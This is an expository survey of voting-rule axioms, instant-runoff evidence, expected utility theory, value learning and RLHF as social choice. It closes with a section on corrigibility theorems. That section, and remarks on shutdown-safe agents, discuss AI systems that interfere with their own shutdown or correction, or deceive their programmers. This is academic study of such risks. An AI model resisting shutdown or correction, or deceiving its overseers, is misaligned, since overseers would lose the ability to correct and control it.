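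Both rules have been used in practice, at the University of Melbourne and in municipal elections in Marquette, Michigan. Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933, reportedly because the count was too complicated.

A more serious defect is that Baldwin and Nanson both violate monotonicity when there are more than two candidates, as Holliday and Pacuit note. Suppose eleven voters cast the ballots 3 abc, 2 bca, 4 cab and 2 bac. The Borda scores are 12 for a, 11 for b and 10 for c, so Baldwin removes c, and a beats b by 7 to 4. If the two bac voters raise a to first place, the scores become 14, 9 and 10. Baldwin then removes b, and c beats a by 6 to 5.

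## What each voting rule gives up, and whether the theorems can choose among them

Instant-runoff voting fails monotonicity, as Baldwin's and Nanson's rules do, and far more electorates use it. The table compares it with the main rules from the earlier sections. "Yes" means the rule meets the condition in every profile, so one exception is enough for a "no". The reinforcement column gives the kind of outcome for which each rule satisfies that axiom.

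| Rule | IIA | Condorcet-consistency | Reinforcement | Clone independence | No gain from abstaining | Monotonicity | Deterministic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | Winners | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borda | No | No | Winners | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instant runoff | No | No | Rankings only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kemeny | No | Yes | Rankings only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
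| Minimax | No | Yes | No | No | Only with three alternatives | Yes | Yes |
| Split Cycle | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries | No | Yes | Lotteries, except in some ties | Yes | No | No | No |

Most of these entries follow from results in earlier sections, and short arguments cover the rest. IIA concerns collective rankings, but its natural version for winners requires that the winner not change from x to y unless some voter changes their order of x and y. The nine-voter cycle (4 abc, 2 bca, 3 cab) shows that all seven rules violate this version. If every voter moves b to last place, the winner changes from a to c under plurality, Borda, Kemeny, minimax and Split Cycle, although nobody has reordered a and c. If every voter instead moves a to last place, nobody reorders b and c, but instant runoff changes its winner from c to b, and the maximal lottery goes from giving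 c five times b's chance of winning to electing b with certainty.

Minimax fails clone independence in the earlier example where it elects d even though a, b and c each beat d by one vote. These three can be clones, and any one of them would win if the other two left the ballot.

Kemeny, minimax and Split Cycle are monotonic because moving a winner, a, up in voters' rankings changes only the margins between a and other alternatives, always in a's favour. Under minimax, a's defeats cannot grow and no rival's defeats can shrink. Under Kemeny, rankings with a at the top gain at least as much agreement with the voters as any other ranking. Under Split Cycle, a majority against a that was the weakest in its cycle remains the weakest.

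Reading instant runoff's elimination order backwards gives a ranking of the candidates. Boehmer and colleagues report that this ranking satisfies reinforcement. If two electorates can eliminate the candidates in the same order, then in each round the same candidate has the fewest first places in both electorates, and therefore in the two combined.

Under the Borda rule, two districts with the same winner will keep that winner if they merge, no voter can get a better result by not voting, and a winning candidate can't lose by moving up on a ballot. But a candidate whom a majority prefers to every rival may lose, and a party may gain by nominating more candidates.

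Instant runoff removes this incentive to nominate copies, but it gives up all three of Borda's guarantees about winners and still may not elect a Condorcet winner. It does satisfy later-no-harm, a condition missing from the table, which means that naming a second choice can never hurt a voter's first choice. This holds because a voter's lower choices count only after the higher ones are eliminated. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* tests this condition among others. Borda violates later-no-harm, which is why two voters in the seven-voter profile could elect a by moving b from second place to last.

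### Instant runoff in Alaska

In August 2022, Alaska used instant runoff to fill its seat in the House of Representatives. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) uses the ballots from that election to illustrate most of the method's faults. With write-in candidates left out, Democrat Mary Peltola had 75,799 first choices, and Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 58,974 and 53,810. Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin 91,277 to 86,044.

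Begich was the Condorcet winner. Voters preferred him to Palin by about 101,000 to 64,000, and to Peltola by about 88,000 to 79,000. (The paper's text gives him 93,052 votes against Peltola, but its table of ballots adds up to 87,888.) Several paradoxes follow:

- If Palin had not run, Begich would have won, so she was a spoiler.
- If 6,000 voters who ranked only Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have gone out first, and Peltola would have lost to Begich. The extra support would have cost Peltola the seat.
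- If 5,400 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed at home, Palin would again have gone out first, and they would have got their second choice instead of their last.

Instant runoff also ranks Palin above Begich, although he would have beaten her easily if Peltola had withdrawn. This violates independence at the top, one of the axioms in Young's 1988 theorem on the Kemeny rule. Apart from its treatment of ties, instant runoff satisfies all the theorem's other axioms.

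The table's axioms do not cover another problem, because the theorems behind the table assume that every voter ranks every alternative. Of Begich's supporters, 11,262 ranked nobody else, so their ballots played no part in the final round, and Peltola won with 48.4% of all the ballots. Graham-Squire and McCune studied 182 American elections without a first-round majority and found that winners often lacked a majority of all the ballots, while the method's other failures were rare.

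### How often majorities form cycles

The table gives the same "no" to a rule that fails constantly and to one that fails once in a thousand elections. Ranked ballots from real elections now make it possible to tell these cases apart. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections:

| Collection | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
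| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The Scottish elections mostly fill several seats, and parties often nominate more than one candidate, so they are an imperfect guide to contests for a single office. The online polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, whereas the American elections averaged about 71,000 voters and five candidates. Ties and narrow majorities are more likely in small groups, which probably explains much of the difference. A committee or a group of friends therefore has more reason than a city to care how a rule handles cycles.

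Even when there is a cycle, the choice among Condorcet-consistent rules may not affect who wins. In the 16 political elections without a Condorcet winner, Todd and Volić found that minimax, ranked pairs and Markus Schulze's related method chose the same winner except where there were ties.

One of the two American cases was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Instant runoff, Kemeny, minimax and Split Cycle all elect Hutchinson. Plurality elects Resnick. Borda also elects him, by two and a half points, if a voter's unranked candidates share the remaining points equally. A maximal lottery gives Hutchinson a 62% chance, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%. In practice, the count caused more trouble than the cycle, because an error in the county's instant-runoff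 procedure led it to declare Resnick the winner at first. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) warns that decisions about how to handle certain ballots can also affect who wins.

### How often instant runoff fails

The same paper notes that an instant-runoff election shows the spoiler effect whenever there is no Condorcet winner or the Condorcet winner loses. Either way, a majority prefers some losing candidate to the winner, and that candidate would win if only the two of them ran. When there is no Condorcet winner, as in Oakland, the same happens under any rule that follows the majority when only two candidates remain, so no rule in the table could have avoided a spoiler there.

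Graham-Squire and McCune cite an earlier study that found spoilers in two of 170 American elections. Todd and Volić's larger American collection contains at least four, in Alaska, Oakland, Burlington (mayor, 2009) and Minneapolis (council, 2021). Monotonicity failures are about as rare. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) counts the documented cases among 361 elections, 30 of them Scottish and the rest American. In five (1.4%), the winner could have lost by gaining support, and in three (0.8%), a loser could have won by losing support. Two (0.6%) had a no-show paradox.

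The paper mainly studies a related failure, in which a losing candidate would have won if more people who ranked that candidate last had voted. It finds this failure two to six times as often as the other paradoxes.

Reinforcement appears to be a bigger problem. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, conclude that instant runoff is "highly susceptible" to violations when there are three candidates. Their test asks whether there is any way to divide the ballots into two groups that would both elect the same losing candidate. The Alaskan ballots can be divided like this:

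| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| First choices for Begich | 25,000 | 28,810 |
| First choices for Palin | 35,000 | 23,974 |
| First choices for Peltola | 24,000 | 51,799 |
| Eliminated first | Peltola | Palin |
| Final round | Begich beats Palin, 49,000 to 35,000 | Begich beats Peltola, 52,784 to 51,799 |

Begich wins in both groups but loses the state. This requires the first group to contain every Palin supporter who did not rank Begich second, and only those Peltola supporters who did. No real boundary would separate voters this way. The test therefore shows that a violation is possible, but gives little evidence of how often two actual districts would produce one.

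Brandt and colleagues cite a calculation by Heilmaier that, in large electorates with three candidates, minimax violates reinforcement for 0.37% of the pairs of profiles with a common winner. This figure is not comparable to McCune and Wilson's, even though it seems much better. It covers all such pairs, whereas McCune and Wilson search for the worst way to divide a single electorate.

The evidence on abstention under Condorcet-consistent rules comes from calculations and simulations. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) cites a study of six such rules. With four alternatives, the probability of the no-show paradox was below 4% for every rule except Copeland's, which elects the alternative with the best record of pairwise wins and losses.

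The clone column is harder to test because exact clones do not exist in real political elections, as *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) notes.

### Real elections and simulated ones

The choice between instant runoff and a Condorcet-consistent rule seems to make little difference in real elections. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 elections, roughly half of them political, and concludes that the two kinds of rule resist spoilers best and agree in the overwhelming majority of cases. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, explain that with three candidates, instant runoff fails to elect a Condorcet winner only if that candidate has the fewest first choices, as Begich did, because any other Condorcet winner reaches the final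 round and wins it.

A simulation in *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025) produced very different results. Plurality and instant runoff came last on every measure, and a large gap separated Condorcet-consistent rules from the rest.

Part of the explanation may be that simulations produce difficult elections more often. McCune and Wilson note that models predict far more monotonicity failures than appear in real elections. Their own results also depend heavily on the model. When all possible profiles are equally likely, instant runoff elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 1.8% of large three-candidate elections. In some models with highly polarized voters, it elects the candidate with the lowest total utility more than 20% of the time. Records of past elections are limited too, because parties and voters had already adapted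 to the rule in force. A new rule might attract different candidates, and we cannot learn from the old ballots how it would treat those candidates.

Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, do not think low rates settle the matter. Graham-Squire and McCune had argued that voters are unlikely to try to cause a monotonicity paradox. Fox and Bruyns reply that ordinary campaigning could cause one by accident. Suppose that, a week before the Alaskan election, 6,000 of Palin's eventual supporters had intended to rank Peltola first and Palin second. Begich would have been on course to win, and Peltola would have won because she lost their support to Palin. Nobody could detect this from the final ballots. The argument is sound, but it gives no reason to think that such accidents are common.

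Fox and Bruyns tested five versions of Borda on 421 American elections. None of the versions can violate monotonicity, and a candidate with a majority of first choices rarely or never lost, depending on the version. But voters could have gained by shortening their ballots or insincerely raising a compromise candidate more often than under instant runoff. A city that switched from instant runoff to Borda would therefore eliminate monotonicity failures, which are rare and which nobody can plan, but create more frequent opportunities for strategic voting.

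### Whether axioms can settle the choice

Even when we know how often each rule fails, we still have to decide which failures matter, and that decision can favour a particular rule. Adding a column for later-no-harm to the table, for example, would improve instant runoff's record. The way failures are labelled can also favour a rule. Fox and Bruyns call monotonicity and no-show failures "antidemocratic", and class the failures to which Borda is more prone separately, as manipulation. They argue that a voter who shortens a ballot to help a favourite at least gets the intended effect, whereas a candidate who loses by gaining votes does not. The distinction is reasonable, but someone who worries mainly about dishonest voting could rank the manipulation failures as worse.

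Authors can also tailor axioms to a rule. In Freeman, Brill and Conitzer's 2014 characterization of instant runoff, the axioms of independence at the bottom and reinforcement for last place nearly describe eliminating candidates from the bottom, so they will hardly persuade anyone who doubts that this is fair. Their clone axiom is more informative, because people can want it without having a particular rule in mind. Authors sometimes tailor a rule to an axiom. Todd and Volić abandoned an earlier version of their own method because it did not always elect the Condorcet winner.

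Another difficulty is that a rule can have more than one characterization. The survey by Chebotarev and Shamis lists several for Borda alone. Young's uses cancellation, while one by Farkas and Nitzan uses closeness to unanimity, so someone who rejects cancellation may still find a reason to accept Borda. But a supporter of Kemeny can cite theorems too, so the disagreement about rules becomes a disagreement about axioms. This is some progress, since people can judge an axiom without knowing which candidate it will help, and a single small profile may be enough to change their minds about it.

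In his foreword to the handbook by Brandt and colleagues, Hervé Moulin says axioms can serve as a filter for evaluating existing institutions and can identify an optimal rule when several principles converge on it. In voting the principles do not converge, since reinforcement for winners and Condorcet-consistency are both attractive but lead to different rules. Readers who regard some condition as essential can therefore use the table to rule out methods, but it does not settle the choice for those who would like all the conditions.

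In *On the Axiomatic Method and Its Recent Applications to Game Theory and Resource Allocation* (2001), the economist William Thomson says the purpose of the method is to find out which combinations of properties are compatible and to describe all the rules that satisfy each combination. This aim does not require the theorems to converge on one rule. A theorem that singles out one rule contributes to the overall description and need not be read as a recommendation. On this view, rival characterizations are useful because each relates the rule to different alternatives. An axiom tailored to a particular rule does little harm but adds little to the description.

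Not every voting rule has an axiomatic characterization. Chebotarev and Shamis complained in the 1990s that only a few scoring procedures had one, although management science, psychometrics and sports tournaments relied on many others. The lack of a characterization is weak evidence against a rule, because it may only mean that nobody has found one yet. Governments used instant runoff, for example, long before it was characterized in 2014.

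Axioms can also justify a particular outcome without selecting a rule for every election. Arthur Boixel and Ulle Endriss developed this idea in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (2020), where a justification consists of axioms that the voters accept and specific applications of them that together leave only one possible outcome. Suppose five voters submit the rankings abc, bca, cab, bac and bac. Anonymity and neutrality require a three-way tie on the first three ballots. The last two ballots both rank b first, so b should win alone on those, and by reinforcement b must win alone on all five. A voter who accepts these principles has a reason to accept b, whatever rule the group used.

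In the seven-voter profile (3 abc, 2 bca, 1 bac, 1 cab), both a and b have justifications of this kind. Condorcet-consistency alone justifies a, and Young's four axioms for Borda justify b. Voters who find all five principles attractive must give up at least one of Young's axioms to choose a, or Condorcet-consistency to choose b.

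## Coherence and value learning: the characterizations agent theory already has

Agent theory's best-known positive result is slightly older than Arrow's theorem. In 1947 John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that an agent satisfies four axioms if and only if it maximizes expected utility. Researchers call such an agent coherent. Later theorems each drop one axiom and describe the agents that satisfy the rest. Value learning, the attempt to use people's behaviour, choices or feedback to infer what they want, also has impossibility theorems and positive results. When the feedback comes from many people, the axioms of voting theory apply directly.

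### The expected utility theorem

The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the axioms in roughly this form:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
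- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. Independence here is a condition on mixing lotteries and is not directly related to Arrow's IIA.

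Expected utility maximizers satisfy the axioms. For the converse, suppose there are finitely many outcomes. By continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Let u(x) be the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, replacing every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent leaves the lottery equally good. Every lottery is therefore as good as one between the best and worst outcomes, where the chance of the best is the expected value of u. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it maximizes expected utility.

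Like Young's theorem on scoring rules, this theorem characterizes a family with one member for each utility function, up to scale and zero point. The axioms do not restrict what the agent wants.

### Dropping one axiom at a time

Robert Aumann studied agents without complete preferences in 1962. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that the other expected utility axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, characterize agents with a set of utility functions. Such an agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every function in the set. Their proof covers a broad class of outcome spaces, including all finite ones. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that in more general spaces, a standard form of continuity is enough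 if the dimension is countable but not if it is uncountable.

Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The numbers below are one way to represent that choice, with a painting added as a third option.

| Outcome | Utility as wealth | Utility as sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 5 |
| Egg, minus a dollar | 9 | 4 |
| Album | 5 | 10 |
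| Painting | 7 | 7 |

The agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but it has no preference between either of these and the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an extra dollar would settle the choice for an indifferent agent. The agent also has no preference between the painting and either the egg or the album. But a coin toss between the egg and the album has an expected value of 7.5 under both utility functions, so the agent prefers the toss to the painting. A coherent agent could prefer the toss only if it also preferred the egg or the album to the painting. Each utility function has a veto over the agent's preferences, much as each voter has in Gibbard's oligarchies.

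Without continuity, an agent can have ranked priorities, as Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. Suppose an agent first minimizes the probability of a data breach and considers profit only to break ties. Continuity would require it to accept some tiny added risk of a breach in exchange for more profit, but it accepts no added risk. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) suggests that an AI system could rank its developer's instructions above its users' in this way. Profit would hardly ever affect the choice of the agent in the example, though, because almost every action slightly changes the risk of a breach.

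Without independence, an agent can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose it values a lottery at the lowest possible payment, plus each further increase multiplied by the square of the probability of receiving it. It values $30 for certain at 30 and an even chance of $100 or nothing at 25, so it prefers the $30. Suppose each option is then replaced with a coin toss between that option and $100. The first becomes an even chance of $30 or $100, worth 30 + 70/4 = 47.5. The second becomes a three-quarters chance of $100, worth 56.25, so the agent now prefers the second. Menahem Yaari characterized rules of this kind in 1987 using an axiom about mixing payments instead of probabilities, and John Quiggin's rank-dependent theory of 1982 also allows a utility function for money. *Yaari's Dual Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Maccheroni, 2004) extends Yaari's theory to incomplete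 preferences.

Peter Fishburn's 1982 theory drops transitivity and weakens independence. It compares two lotteries by averaging, over pairs of outcomes drawn one from each lottery, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers the first outcome to the second. Maximal lotteries are optimal under the same kind of comparison when the numbers are voters' margins between outcomes.

### Whether avoiding exploitation requires coherence

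AI safety researchers have often argued that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms because incoherent agents lose things they value. The argument relies on supposed coherence theorems, which would show that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Such a strategy leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.

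Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. The expected utility theorem does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Money-pump arguments, however, use a series of offers that would exploit an agent with a particular defect. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives one against cyclic preferences that works even if the agent knows all the offers in advance. Suppose the agent has A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It is first offered the chance to pay a small sum to keep A and end the series. If it refuses, it can exchange A for B. If it refuses again, it can exchange A for C. At the last stage it would accept C, because it prefers C to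 A. Foreseeing this, it would accept B at the second stage, because it prefers B to C. Its choice at the first stage is therefore between B and A minus the payment. If the payment is small enough, the agent pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

The money pump for completeness is weaker. Suppose the agent has the egg and can exchange it for the album, and then exchange the album for the egg minus a dollar. Its preferences allow both exchanges but don't require them, so it may end up a dollar poorer but doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose an option worse than one it previously turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has exchanged the egg for the album would keep the album. He proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers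 and its own later choices.

The policy gives the agent a reason to object to an exchange, which answers one reply to Thornley, that an exploiter can decide the direction of each exchange because an agent without a preference will not object. Gustafsson has a stronger reply. He rejects policies of this kind because they make past options relevant, which conflicts with a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent has the album, it can no longer get the egg, and nothing still available is better than the egg minus a dollar.

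If an agent with incomplete preferences regards either option as permissible whenever it faces a gap in its preferences, it cannot both satisfy separability and be guaranteed to avoid dominated strategies. Gustafsson keeps separability and concludes that rationality requires complete preferences, while Thornley keeps the gaps and lets past options affect choices. Thornley seems right that avoiding exploitation does not by itself characterize expected utility maximizers. Even Gustafsson finds only "almost" a money pump for continuity, and Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

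The two also address different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while the argument about AI needs a prediction of how advanced systems will behave. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker accepts that competition favours systems that nobody can pump for resources, but sees no equally compelling reason to expect more than that. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley later used incomplete preferences in a proposal for agents that do not resist shutdown.

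### Separating values from errors

Incomplete preferences also make people harder to learn from. Training data for chatbots often come from annotators who must choose the better of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable options can look irrational, because they may choose differently when they see the same pair again.

A choice can reflect either a person's values or their mistakes, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents their values, and a planner P, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour π = P(R). This behaviour is compatible with every reward function, because for each one some planner produces π, such as the planner that ignores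 the reward and always outputs π.

One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not help much. Each of the following explanations fits the behaviour:

- The person is perfectly rational and values nothing except acting exactly as they do.
- The person values nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- The person has the opposite of their true values and always pursues the opposite of what they value.

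The first two need only a description of π and a few extra lines of code. Any other explanation also yields π when its planner is applied to its reward function, so it can be simpler than these two by at most a small constant. The last explanation is the true one with two signs changed. An AI system that adopted it and competently pursued the inferred values would do the opposite of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs assumptions about human rationality that cannot be inferred from behaviour.

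*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies limits on preference deduction as a problem of indistinguishability and Arrow's theorem as a tradeoff. Arrow's conditions conflict with one another, so relaxing one of them helps. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, different values produce the same data, so only further assumptions or other kinds of data can help.

### How much each kind of data reveals

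In 2023 Joar Skalse and co-authors worked out what an observer can learn if the planner is known. For each kind of data, they describe exactly which reward functions produce the same data. Many of their results involve potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor for later rewards and Φ can be any function of the state. Over a whole course of events, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. All courses of events with the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best choice does not change.

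| Data | Changes to the reward function that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| The choices, in every state, of someone who makes worse choices exponentially less often | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its expected reward |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and any change to events that cannot occur |
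| Preferences over lotteries of courses of events | The same as for noisy comparisons, and multiplication by a positive number |

Only the last kind of data leaves the scale unknown, as in the expected utility theorem. Noisy comparisons reveal the scale because people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger, and the observer knows how quickly mistakes decrease as that difference grows.

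Only some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both cases produces the same choices as 2 for sun and 0 for rain. If the climate changes and the chance of sun falls to 10%, the action is still worth 1 under the first reward function but only 0.2 under the second. Comparisons between courses of events, such as the action followed by sun and the action followed by rain, would have shown the difference. These theorems therefore indicate which data to collect. However, they assume the planner, which nobody can observe according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so they do not remove that problem.

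### Preference learning as a Borda election

A common way to train chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score responses from these comparisons, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that an annotator prefers x to y with probability

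σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Standard preference learning treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared scale of quality. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what the method does when annotators really want different things. They proved that if the data cover all pairs of responses equally and the model can give each response any score, the learned rewards rank the responses by the Borda rule.

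Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the reward model fits the data as well as possible, each response x satisfies

Σ σ(r(x) − r(z)) = Σ (share of annotators who prefer x to z),

where both sums run over the other responses z. The right side is x's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. If we add σ(0) = ½ to the left side for x against itself, it becomes the same increasing function of r(x) for every response. A higher Borda score therefore means a higher reward.

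In the seven-voter profile (3 abc, 2 bca, 1 bac, 1 cab), the best-fitting reward model gives b a reward of about 1.02, a 0.82 and c 0. It predicts that 55% of annotators prefer b to a, but only three of the seven do. RLHF would therefore favour b over a, the Condorcet winner. Young's axioms for Borda, including cancellation, describe this method's assumptions about disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned about the difference between Borda and average utility. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer other information by 1 unit of utility, while the remaining 20% prefer the grant information by 10 units. Including the grant information would raise average utility by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 units, but the comparisons show only that 80% of users prefer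 the other information. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under Borda.

Borda's sensitivity to clones matters here too, because a language model can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report that Procaccia and others (2025) proved that standard Bradley–Terry learning is not robust to near-copies, and proposed a remedy. The remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, so responses in crowded regions count for less. Its guarantee depends on the distance measure used to compare responses.

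Many developers reduce the annotators' judgments on each pair to a majority vote before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the method then follows Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise wins. This step can therefore change which voting rule the method follows.

### Axioms that reward models violate

Real reward models cannot give every response an arbitrary score, because they must also score responses that nobody has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which each response's reward is a weighted sum of its numerical features, and each voter's ranking also comes from such a sum. It proves that Bradley–Terry learning, and any similar method that minimizes a convex loss, violates both Pareto and pairwise majority consistency. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majorities form a ranking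 that some weighted sum can produce, the method outputs that ranking.

The table adapts their example but omits the near-copies of responses a and b. Two thirds of the voters weight the features by 1 and 3, and the other third by −1 and 0. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the original proof contains an incorrect weight, which is easy to correct.)

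| Response | Features | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Learned reward, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

Every voter prefers c′ to c, but c′ receives the lower reward. The voters disagree about a, b and c, and the best fit spaces these three equally, which requires a weight of about 0.47 on the first feature and almost none on the second. Since c′ is slightly lower than c on the first feature, its reward is lower too. The unanimous preference for c′ has little influence on the weights because c and c′ are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss.

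Ge and colleagues prove that every rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto if a weighted sum must produce its ranking. Their own rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it chooses the response that beats the most others by majority, among those that some weighted sum can put there without violating Pareto or changing the places already filled. The rule satisfies both axioms, elects any response that a majority ranks first, and never demotes the top response when a voter raises it. It runs in polynomial time.

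This proves that the axioms are compatible, but it does not characterize the rule, since other rules may satisfy them too. The rule also violates a form of reinforcement for rankings. Restricting Kemeny to the rankings that weighted sums can produce preserves reinforcement but violates Pareto, and when Ge and colleagues add Pareto as a constraint, reinforcement fails. Both axioms are easy to satisfy in ordinary voting, and unrestricted Kemeny satisfies both, so the conflict comes from the restriction to weighted sums.

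### Later attempts to restore the axioms

Pareto can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. For degree d, their counterexample needs only three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 responses. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer.

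They then change the data instead. Linear rewards satisfy Pareto, even for responses outside the training data, if the comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space, the two responses in every comparison are the same distance apart, and some further assumptions hold. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real data will rarely be so regular, but the result suggests that developers could improve a reward model by choosing which responses to compare.

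Hollender and Kraiczy argue that Pareto matters even though large groups of annotators are seldom unanimous, because the voters can also be principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which some developers use to guide training. Unanimity is common with two or three principles, and if Pareto is violated, a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another can still receive a higher reward.

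Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the axioms. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of the six strict rankings, because the middle response always ranks second. They therefore allow a separate adjustment to each response's reward and calculate the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the axioms. When the majorities form a cycle, they discard enough majorities to break it but keep every unanimous preference. The adjustments don't help with new responses, so a second method also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences, its linear reward had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

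Nash learning from human feedback avoids rewards altogether. It trains a model to produce responses that annotators would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. Halpern and colleagues explain that for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and without the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery. The characterization of maximal lotteries by Brandl and colleagues therefore applies to an alignment method, at least in this idealized case. If annotators are very reliable and each makes one comparison, with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, no method has a better worst-case guarantee for average utility than Nash learning, and Borda's guarantee is weaker. But a near-copy of a response can change the probabilities of the others, however close it is to the original, even though an exact copy cannot.

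## 2015 to 2026: impossibility theorems about shutdown and correction

An AI system that has learned the wrong values does less harm if people can correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with such interventions, and looked for a utility function that would produce this behavior. None of their candidates met all their requirements. Later theorems cover agents that do not maximize expected utility, and list the conditions that lead an agent to interfere with its own shutdown, so that designers can look for a condition to drop.

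### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues expect at least four things of a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

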